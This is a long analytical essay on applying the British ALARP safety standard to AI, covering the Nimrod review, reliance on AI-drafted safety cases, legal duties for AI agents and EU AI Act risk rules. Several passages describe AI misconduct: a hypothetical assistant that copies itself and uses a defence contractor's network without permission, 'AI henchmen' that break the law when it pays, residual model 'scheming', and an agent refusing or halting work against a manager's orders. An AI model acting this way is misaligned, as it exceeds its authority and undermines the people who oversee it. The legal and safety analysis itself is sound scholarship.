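The aircraft already had a safety case. BAE Systems, the defence company, drew it up with the ministry's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish". An officer signed off the safety case without checking it carefully.

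In a speech years later, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the aircraft had been declared safe in a large amount of paperwork "when manifestly it was not". Anyone reading the hazard log, the list of dangers the team had identified, should have doubted that conclusion. He found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", which meant that much of the work of assessing and controlling them was unfinished (review summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

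He traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise to confirm what everyone already believed. The flying record was weak evidence for that assumption. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, even 30 years without a single fire of this kind would show only that the fleet should expect fewer than one every ten years. The aircraft was also aging, which made its record an increasingly unreliable guide to its future safety.

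The people involved were also short of time and money. Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes a ministry preoccupied with reorganizing and with cutting its logistics costs by 20% in five years. In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned of low staffing, declining experience and a general sense of being overstretched.

Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He criticised safety cases that were too long and obscure, written by contractors with little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audited only for correct procedure. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes his conclusion that there was a "yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety".

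People, not machines, made these decisions. The ministry had a project team, an independent adviser and a sign-off, but nobody read the list of open hazards and refused to sign until the team had dealt with them. The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, many of which aimed to clarify responsibility. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

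One remedy is to have someone argue against the safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in templates for safety cases about autonomous systems, ask writers to list and answer "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be wrong. They also suggest trying to refute the claim with a counter-case. One of their example defeaters is that the case has not dealt with certain hazards. Anyone who had raised this about the Nimrod could have confirmed it from the hazard log.

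### Deferring to a machine

People who take advice from AI can make the same mistake in a new way. The author of a safety case can now get a fluent, complete-looking draft in minutes, and the reviewer may find it easier to correct the draft than to think about what it omits.

Experiments suggest that people rely on such advice when they shouldn't. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which using AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials. Shaw and Nave argue that AI now works as a third system of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation, and warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people let the AI's answer replace their own reasoning.

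Neither study was about safety engineers, who have training and a professional duty to be suspicious. The evidence from workplaces is thinner. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 20% of workers had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an error in an AI safety document. That figure counts witnesses rather than faulty documents, and it means little without a comparable figure for documents people wrote unaided.

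HSE's ThinkSHARP project, which studies how relying on AI affects people's performance in major-hazard industries, may provide better evidence. In a March bulletin, HSE (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to complete an anonymous survey by 17 April and to volunteer for interviews. No findings seem to have appeared by early December 2026. A survey can show how professionals use AI, but those who have stopped checking its work may not realise they have, so the project will need other methods to find out how often people stop checking.

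Siddique describes four ways an AI's draft could make a competent engineer perform worse, and argues that their effects multiply. The AI's categories shape what the engineer looks for. Checking the draft takes time away from independent searching. Siddique estimates, but has not measured, that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort. Engineers also doubt a hazard they found themselves if the AI didn't mention it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the whole job.

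Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards, and that when the AI has missed a hazard, each of the four effects cuts the engineer's chance of finding it by a fifth. That chance falls to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 29%. If the engineer and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, the chance stays at 70%, assuming that managers don't cut the time and that the two tend to miss different things.

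| Way of working | Hazards found if the AI alone finds 50% | Hazards found if the AI alone finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer without AI | 70% | 70% |
| Engineer reviews the AI's draft | 64% | 93% |
| Both work separately, then combine lists | 85% | 97% |

With the weaker AI, reviewing a draft is worse than using no AI. Changing only the order of work produces a large improvement with the same tool.

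### If the AI is the better analyst

Someone could reply that the right-hand column matters most now. In studies Siddique cites, 64% of AI-generated responses in one hazard analysis contained useful information, and experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions ChatGPT-4 listed in another. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested. If today's AI finds far more hazards and measures than the staff do, insisting on human judgement might lead to deaths.

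This is a strong argument for using AI as an adviser. In the example, even careless use of a good AI beats the unaided engineer by 23 percentage points. The order of work still matters, because reviewing the draft leaves 7% of hazards undiscovered, while working separately leaves 3%. A company that can spare an hour of an engineer's time should usually have the engineer look for hazards before anyone opens the draft.

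Having such an adviser also changes what the company can be expected to know. Searching for safety measures used to take scarce expert time, so a small firm could reasonably stop after a short list. Stopping there is much harder to justify when a thorough search costs a few pounds. The search also leaves a dated record, so a prosecutor could ask why the company rejected a particular measure.

If there are 300 suggestions, a manager who has to answer them all by Friday will tick boxes, much as the Nimrod team did. The AI can help by grouping them, estimating their costs and putting the most promising first, and a second system can argue against that ranking. The company can also check whether its reviewers are still reading by occasionally planting an error in a draft and counting how many of them catch it.

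A manager can keep the decision without redoing an analysis that the AI does better. Overruling good advice on a hunch may make the workplace more dangerous, and managers should record their reasons for doing so just as they would for accepting a risk. The board could adopt a rule in advance that the company takes every measure the adviser recommends below a certain cost per death prevented, unless a named person writes down why not. The board would still answer for the threshold and the quality of the adviser, and have to review both, but a busy manager's failure to respond would no longer count as a refusal. In the warehouse, the £15,000 barrier would go up unless somebody signed a reason for leaving it out.

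## Could an AI agent owe the duty itself?

The adviser in the warehouse recommends measures and waits for a person to act. Suppose the company replaces it with an agent that runs the whole site. The agent reads the 1974 Act, HSE's guidance and the accident book, notices that the trucks pass too close to the packing area, and asks for a steel barrier. When a manager tells it to run the trucks at full speed without one, it refuses. This agent does much more than keep an expected cost below *d*. It behaves much like a conscientious employer, which is a reason to consider putting the duty on the agent itself.

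The question of whether an AI agent could owe the duty itself combines three claims: that the agent should consider which precautions are reasonable, that it should bear legal duties of its own, and that its duty should relieve the company that uses it of responsibility. Legal scholars who have written on the subject mostly accept the first claim and disagree about the second. Few defend the third, although it would matter most to a company on trial.

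### Agents designed to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. It defines an agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. The agent that runs the warehouse might meet this definition, though the policy that steers a truck does not.

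They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their principal more harm than good. In the warehouse, an AI henchman would weigh the barrier's £15,000 cost against the chance of an HSE inspection. A law-following agent would check whether the law requires the barrier and ignore the odds of getting caught.

To explain how an agent could owe duties, O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new legal category, the "legal actor". The law would attribute the agent's actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it, but need not give it rights. A legal person, such as a human being or a company, has both rights and duties. They argue that the two can exist separately because the law already protects some people who owe few duties, such as children. Examples of duties without rights are much harder to find. The historical one is slavery, which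 they mention for completeness and reject as a model. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) suggests a more acceptable comparison with some entities that Spanish law recognizes even though they lack legal personality.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity can owe a duty if it can reason about the duty and change its behaviour to comply. They write that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The example is weaker than it looks because, if such knives existed, Parliament could require manufacturers to sell no other kind and would not need to impose a duty on the knife.

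Their own enforcement proposals mostly work this way. Their sample rules apply to people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. One would require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, and another would make deployers strictly liable if their agents break it. The agent's duty would mainly be the standard for judging what those people did. They are most confident about rules for agents in government, where officials' immunities make lawsuits less effective, and unsure how much to require of private businesses.

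Much of the wider debate is about whether a machine can have intentions, since many crimes require intent. This matters little for ALARP because sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act prescribe a result, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove what anyone intended.

### Reasoning as which human?

An agent can reason about precautions without owing anybody a duty. The survey *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) discusses designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to them if they were human, whether or not those rules do apply. It adds that AI systems are not currently legal actors and that its approach doesn't require treating them as legal persons. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) similarly notes that an agent's conduct will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agent's legal status.

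For safety at work, "as if human" doesn't specify which human's duties the agent should follow. A porter owes only reasonable care and cooperation, while the hospital, as employer, owes the full ALARP duty. An agent that reasoned like a porter would drive carefully past the packing area and might mention that it was crowded. To find the barrier and work out whether the law requires it, the agent has to reason from the employer's duty, even though it has none of the employer's powers. Designers have to choose between these roles, and the employer's is better for an agent that runs a whole site.

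AI systems are good enough at legal reasoning for this to be useful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, but that the company's o3 was earning several A+ grades by spring 2025.

The same document also reports that language models share a bias of human jurors, a finding more worrying for ALARP. When jurors decide whether it was negligent to leave out a precaution, they give much more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. Most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more.

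HSE's inspectors also begin with what competent firms usually do, but they treat good practice as a minimum. If no rival warehouse has a barrier, an agent with the jurors' bias may decide that this one doesn't need one either, even though the barrier costs less than half of what its safety benefit is worth. The company can reduce this risk by having the agent list measures and compare their costs and benefits before it looks at what other firms do. It can also test the agent by describing the same barrier twice, once as standard in the industry and once as unheard of. If the agent calculates the same costs and benefits both times but recommends the barrier only when it is described as standard, the agent has the bias.

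Where the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict what a court would decide instead of relying on its own interpretation. The prediction would have to exclude illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence. Even then, the agent might not be able to predict the outcome. In the Baker case on factory noise, judges disagreed about when average employers should have acted, with dates ranging from the late 1970s to 1990. An agent advising a factory in 1985 could have understood the law perfectly and still not known which view would win. But the employer bears the burden of proof, so an agent in that much doubt should usually recommend the precaution.

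### When should the agent refuse?

Refusing unsafe work is harder to get right than recommending measures. If running the trucks without the barrier breaches the Act, an agent that never broke the law would stop every truck until somebody installed the barrier. It would also stop work over every other missing measure that was required, and most workplaces probably lack a few.

The Institute for Law & AI compares this kind of automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law, as with speed limits. It concludes that agents probably shouldn't obey perfectly, at least for many laws. O'Keefe and colleagues are also open to letting agents take some legal risk.

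A sensible agent would match its response to the danger. It might report the missing barrier, slow the trucks near the packing area in the meantime, and stop them altogether if a serious injury looked likely. In some workplaces, stopping is also risky. Halting a chemical process halfway through, for example, could cause an accident. People therefore have to decide in advance when the agent may refuse and what it should do next, so that it can apply those rules at night when no manager is awake.

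### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) reject the idea that an AI program is a responsible actor. They see it as a technology that some people use and that affects others. They compare it to an agent in the legal sense, such as an employee who makes contracts for a firm, because it creates risks while acting on someone's behalf, though the program has no intentions.

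The law sometimes judges people by what they knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that the best reason for doing so is to protect liberty, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may stop saying or doing valuable things. On their view, today's programs have no liberty to protect, so the law should judge their behaviour by an objective standard, such as reasonableness, and apply that standard to the people and companies behind them. A company could be liable for what a program does on its behalf, for training or supervising it badly, or for offering it to others when harm is foreseeable.

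Their detailed examples come from American law on defamation and copyright, but two of their points apply directly to the warehouse. They would regulate the choice "to use AI in the first place", much as ALARP can require a company to bring back human drivers. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. The British employer's duty is stricter than reasonable care.

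O'Keefe and colleagues cite with approval the point about replacing humans, but use it to support duties for agents. They argue that if an AI replaces a human who owed duties in a job, and the AI owes none, the change leaves an unjust gap. This is partly right in the warehouse. When a driverless truck replaces a driver, the driver's personal duty of care disappears. But the company still has its own duty, and may have to do more to meet it because it can no longer rely on a driver to notice when something is wrong. The gap is therefore a good reason to demand more of the company, but a weaker reason to impose any duty on the truck.

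Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also think the law does not need to give AI systems personhood. They separate an agent's legal status from the questions of how to attribute its conduct and how to govern it. In their view, attribution achieves the practical results that supporters of personhood want.

### What a duty holder has to be able to do

A duty holder under the 1974 Act must be someone whom HSE can order to act, who can carry the burden of proof in court and pay for safety measures, and who can be punished. They should also be able to answer to the people they harm. An agent with duties but no rights or property would do badly on most of these requirements. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an arrangement that would do better.

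They begin with an imaginary case set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and calls in other companies' agents, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can determine which one approved the connection.

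Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so investigators could trace the action to the A-corp and its owners.

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to give AI agents themselves a reason to behave, as well as trace harm to a human, because owners can't watch everything their agents do. An A-corp that had to pay damages would lose money and computing power that its AIs needed for their own goals, so they would take precautions even if they cared nothing about the law. This argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious.

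| What the duty requires | Agent with duties only | A-corp | Warehouse company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying an order to act | Can slow or stop the trucks, unless the company overrides it | Can also buy equipment, if it has the money | Can change the building, the trucks or the business |
| Carrying the burden of proof | Can supply records, but has no right to a lawyer or an appeal | Can hire a lawyer and present evidence | Can do the same, and call its managers as witnesses |
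| Paying for measures | Has no money | Can pay until its assets run out | Pays from the business that creates the risk |
| Suffering punishment | Its operator bears most of the cost of deleting or retraining it | Can lose its assets | Can be fined, and its managers can go to prison |
| Answering to those harmed | Can describe what it did | Can also pay compensation, up to its assets | Can explain its choices, pay, and change how it works |

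The burden of proof is a serious problem for the first column. Several participants at the Cambridge workshop objected that duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing might require rights to a lawyer and an appeal. The Institute for Law & AI accepts this criticism but thinks agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons. The objection is stronger under section 40 of the 1974 Act, because putting the burden of proof on an agent with no right to present evidence would make little sense.

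An AI agent is also difficult to punish. If 50 trucks run copies of the same model, deleting one copy achieves very little, and deleting all of them mainly hurts the company that has to replace them.

An A-corp could in principle meet all five requirements, but its incentives depend on how much it owns. Suppose an A-corp runs the warehouse and faces a 5% chance each year of a £500,000 fine if it leaves out the barrier. The expected fine is £25,000 a year, so it gains by spending £15,000 on the barrier. If it has only £100,000, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss falls to £5,000 and it is better off without the barrier. An owner who wanted to avoid safety costs could therefore keep little money in the A-corp.

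Lawmakers could require A-corps to hold more money or buy insurance. But the Institute for Law & AI reports that insurance doesn't seem to have done much to improve companies' cybersecurity, which may be a similar problem. Holding the owners responsible would work better, and would put the duty back on people. Arbel and colleagues would allow this where the owners could reasonably have prevented the harm.

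In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". The examples include the Roman *universitas* (an early kind of corporation), modern companies, Hindu idols and rivers. Agentic AI reverses this arrangement because it acts in the world without legal status, and sometimes with no identifiable human responsible. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement.

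O'Keefe and colleagues use corporations as a precedent for building obedience to the law into artificial actors. But many of their examples support Rajagopalan, since they involve duties on directors or the power to disqualify directors. Companies follow the law partly because particular people can lose their jobs if the company breaks it.

### A duty beside the employer's

British law already places a duty on employees alongside the employer's. A porter who carelessly rams a visitor with a trolley may be guilty under section 7 of the 1974 Act, but convicting the porter doesn't clear the hospital. Conversely, under the agency law that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, an agent who breaks the law can't escape liability by saying that the principal ordered it.

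If Parliament ever gave AI agents a duty, section 7 would be a better model than sections 2 and 3. An agent would have to use whatever control it had with reasonable care, but wouldn't have to pay for barriers. However, a court can fine a hospital porter, who also has reasons to be careful that the hospital didn't create. An agent's care comes from its design and training, which the company and its suppliers control. A court that found an agent careless would therefore go on to ask who had built, tested and supervised it, which courts can already ask.

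Some workshop participants worried that calling agents "legal actors" would draw attention away from their developers. O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated this. They deny that duties for agents would relieve developers or users of responsibility, and say the term describes the new kind of actor that developers are creating. This is a good answer about how their proposal would work in law, but it is less reassuring about what happens after an accident, when a company has a strong incentive to tell reporters that the agent broke the rules.

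### Should the agent's duty relieve the company?

The best argument for relief is that it can seem unjust to hold someone fully responsible when an agent uses criminal means to carry out their innocent instruction. But the ordinary defence under the 1974 Act already deals with much of this problem. A company that did everything reasonably practicable needs no further relief, however strangely the agent behaved. If the company skipped a reasonable precaution, the agent's misconduct is a poor reason to excuse it.

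The Institute for Law & AI describes a proposal that comes closer to relieving the developer of its duty. Both the AI and its developer would be judged, and the developer would be held to a lower standard the more reasonably the AI had behaved. This might be sensible where the AI's behaviour is the only thing that can prevent harm. In the warehouse, though, an agent could drive impeccably for years while a cheap barrier was missing, so its good driving shouldn't lower the standard for anyone who could have installed one.

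Under another proposal, an AI would count as unreasonable if it caused injuries more often than the average for humans and AIs doing the same kind of work. Suppose similar warehouses average 0.03 deaths a year. The trucks running policy C, with 0.020 deaths a year, would pass even without the barrier. Like the risk limit in training, this test does not depend on what else the company could have done.

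Even supporters of law-following agents don't argue for reducing the operator's duty. Kolt and colleagues stress that designing AI to follow the law is no substitute for holding people liable for the harm the AI causes.

A capable agent would probably make the company's legal position harder. Its request for the barrier, like an adviser's list of measures, would be evidence against a company that ignored it. Switching off the agent's safety suggestions to avoid creating such evidence wouldn't help the company much, because the company is also judged on what it ought to have known, and a court would probably ask why somebody had turned the suggestions off.

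## What do the rules for AI developers demand instead of ALARP?

A company that trains a general-purpose AI model is harder to judge by ALARP than one that runs a warehouse. The AI developer doesn't know who will use the model or for what, some of the worst harms would come from criminals using it, and good practice is not yet settled. Section 3 of the 1974 Act may cover such a company in Britain, as the electric gate case suggests. But the rules written specifically for AI developers mostly use other tests, based on what is technically feasible, what risk is acceptable, or what a model can do.

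### "As far as possible"

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Article 9 of the draft required providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs or education, to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, with no mention of cost.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that requiring developers to reduce risk "as far as possible" was unworkable, because a developer can always add one more safeguard. Its evidence came from European medical device law, which already used the phrase. In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The standards body then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations".

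Manufacturers kept considering economics anyway. The organizations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk, and one trade publication suggested putting the economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, manufacturers demonstrated that they had done everything possible by showing that they had followed the "state of the art", which in this field seems to mean roughly what good companies currently do.

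HSE also starts from good practice, but it decides for itself which practices count. For AI, the leading companies might set the standard by their behaviour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that in January 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If the state of the art is whatever the leading companies do, a commercial decision like Google's could lower the legal standard for everyone else.

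They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness, and suggested ALARP as a possible "third way". ALARP lets a developer consider cost but favours safety, and the disproportion it requires between cost and safety benefit can rise with the risk, which suits rare and very serious harms. It also lets a developer refuse a measure that would ruin the product, such as making an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, safer by reducing its power until it can no longer cut.

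A provider applying ALARP would weigh its own costs against other people's rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognize this problem and want regulators and the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable. Even then, ALARP would fit some of the Act's concerns badly. British regulators put a monetary value on preventing a death, but it is hard to say what a disproportion factor of 3 would mean for a hiring system that discriminates against older applicants.

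### What Article 9 says now

The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". It also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase about feasibility comes from the Parliament's amendments, but the final text omits the Parliament's word "reasonably" before "judged" and its proposal to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant.

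These two tests can give different answers from each other and from ALARP. Suppose an AI system ranks emergency calls, and its provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. Two further measures, a software warning that costs €5,000 a year and a duplicate system that costs €50 million a year, would each prevent 0.01 deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth €2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, ALARP requires the provider to spend up to €200,000 a year on either.

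| Measure | "Technically feasible", read literally | "Acceptable" risk alone | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software warning, €5,000 | Required | Not required | Required |
| Duplicate system, €50 million | Required | Not required | Not required |

Article 9 contains the first two tests but doesn't explain how they relate. A court could interpret the first less strictly by relying on other parts of the Article, which call for "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance".

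Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, goes further and reads Article 9 as ALARP, requiring providers to reduce risk until further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits". Courts may eventually adopt this reading, but those words are not in Article 9, and Teichmann's cited source for the sentence is an article about investment risk.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development or by supplying technical information. It therefore doesn't require the provider to install a steel barrier in a customer's warehouse, much as installing one was not among the actions available to the truck's driving policy. The provider could recommend a barrier in its instructions, but only the customer could install it.

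The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

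The delay is partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Once the EU has formally adopted a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The committees writing the remaining standards may therefore decide how much risk reduction is enough, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared.

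### An earlier clash over absolute wording

The Commission had challenged "reasonably practicable" before. A 1989 directive requires employers to protect their workers "in every aspect related to the work", with no qualification, and its preamble says that safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". Britain implemented the directive through the 1974 Act, which requires only what is reasonably practicable. In March 2005 the Commission took the United Kingdom to court, arguing that British employers could escape responsibility by showing that a precaution was grossly disproportionate.

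In the European Court of Justice case *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the British government replied that the directive required a safe workplace but not a risk-free one, that British courts ignored an employer's finances when they applied the test, and that criminal penalties deter employers better than damages, which employers can insure against.

The Commission's case was weaker than its wording suggested. It accepted that the duty did not mean zero risk, and that an employer might find some risks too small to need any precaution. It insisted only that the employer should remain responsible if an accident followed. The court answered that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not explained what else the absolute duty demanded beyond the British one. The court dismissed the case because the Commission had not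 proved it, but did not go as far as approving the British test.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was less cautious. Its news release on the day of the judgment, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), pointed out that Britain had 1.1 workplace deaths per 100,000 workers in 2003, against an EU average of 2.5. These figures make it hard to argue that the qualification had wrecked safety, but they don't show that it caused the low rate. HSE also observed that some other countries write absolute duties into law and leave their courts to apply them flexibly.

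The court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, agreed that the case should fail but read the directive more strictly. McDonald reported in the New Law Journal in August 2007 that Mengozzi thought the directive ruled out giving employers any defence broader than technical infeasibility. Article 9 of the AI Act now uses almost the same idea. If judges read it as Mengozzi read the directive, a provider could not refuse a safeguard because of its price. National parliaments could not relax this requirement, because the AI Act is a regulation that applies directly, whereas Britain had put the 1989 directive into its own words.

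### Thresholds for general-purpose models

Article 9 covers high-risk systems. The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55 of the same Act, which requires their developers to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 doesn't specify how far developers must mitigate those risks. Each company that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice is asked to explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable.

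One way to decide whether a risk is acceptable is to set a numerical limit in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how other industries do this. In US aviation, for instance, a failure that would prevent safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. An AI developer's limit could therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 depending on which precedent it follows.

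Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example to no more than a one in a million chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. They recommend that companies choose risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, with the risk thresholds informing those decisions but not determining them.

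Their reason is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, rare disasters are hard to estimate in any field, and researchers understand poorly why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about would-be attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a motive to produce a low estimate. They wrote this in 2024, and testing has improved since, but there is still no long record of rare catastrophes to check the estimates against.

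Koessler and colleagues think a regulator can combine ALARP with thresholds, as HSE does in the middle band of its tolerability framework. ALARP has an advantage when estimates are this poor, because a cheap measure can be worth taking over a very wide range of possible risks. Suppose a developer fears an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and a filter would cut the chance of it by a tenth. Under ALARP, the developer must spend up to £20 million per expected death prevented (£2 million times a factor of 10).

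| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths prevented a year | Most the developer must spend a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | £20 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | £200,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | £20,000 |

If the filter costs £10,000 a year, the developer has to install it whichever row is right. A fixed threshold of one in a million wouldn't settle the matter, because nobody could tell whether the company's risk was above or below it. But if the filter costs £1 million, ALARP also requires a good estimate, and the company and its regulator could argue about it for years.

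Comparing a developer's risk with its rivals' raises another problem. Koessler and colleagues think a developer should usually count only the risk its model adds to what already exists. If the baseline includes rivals' expected models, each company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. That excuse is weaker under British safety law, since the firm that fitted the electric gate could not escape the charge by showing that others had also created the danger.

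### Unlikely harm with no upper bound

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, bring ALARP into the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI. They complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but mostly use it for an argument made just before release. In other industries, the argument starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine's safety, for example, depends on decisions made throughout its development, not just on successful test flights.

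OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, reported that a training method cut "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers never intended, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest, as an example, that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Under ALARP, the developer could do so only after asking what else would reduce scheming and what that would cost, neither of which can be worked out from the 1% figure.

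They also raise a harder problem. Even a negligible chance that a model will cause human extinction looks like an infinite risk, because the harm seems so great. They write that ALARP eases this problem because the risk owner may decide that further reductions would be grossly disproportionate and deploy the system anyway.

The arithmetic points the other way. Under the test, the most a developer can have to spend on a measure is:

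```
reduction in probability × deaths × value of preventing a death × disproportion factor
```

If the harm is infinite, so is this figure, however small the reduction in probability. No finite cost could then be disproportionate, and ALARP would require every measure that reduced the risk at all, including never releasing the model. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today are counted, the harm is finite. At £2 million per death and a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £160 billion to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million.

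ALARP does help in other ways. It doesn't require zero risk, so it doesn't forbid an activity merely because disaster is possible. British courts also ignore trivial or fanciful dangers, as the headmaster's case showed. If the chance of extinction from a particular model is fanciful, there is no risk in the legal sense, so the developer has nothing to weigh and the gross disproportion test doesn't apply. But a company that has set thresholds for catastrophes and tests its models against them would find it awkward to call the danger fanciful.

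HSE also sets an upper limit on tolerable risk, which only exceptional reasons can override. For a member of the public, it is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A developer that put that chance at 1% over ten years would be exposing everyone to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. A sensible limit for extinction would be far lower than HSE's, because a limit on one person's risk doesn't account for how many people would die at once.

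Above the limit, a developer can't justify going ahead by showing that further safety measures cost too much. It could cite exceptional reasons, such as medical advances or a more dangerous rival, but a regulator would judge those better than the company that profits.

Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. With present methods, a developer can't reliably show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and a regulator can't show that it is above. The developer is therefore allowed to deploy only if the burden is on the regulator. Putting the burden on developers could block useful technology because of a danger that turns out not to exist, which is a serious drawback. But if the burden is on regulators, the public bears the risk while the evidence comes in, and for extinction the evidence would come too late.

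### Who decides inside the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that links capability thresholds to safeguards. In the 2025 versions, people inside the company made the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. OpenAI's leaders took advice from an internal safety group before deciding, and a board committee oversaw them. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body reviewed the safety case.

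The standards were loose. Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", OpenAI wanted safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind required a safety case that its reviewers found adequate. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A capability threshold has some of the same weakness as a risk limit in training. A model that reaches the threshold gets extra safeguards, but a model just below it may get none of them, even if one would cost almost nothing. Koessler and colleagues also noticed that thresholds can be too strict, because in 2024 companies set them mostly by asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was.

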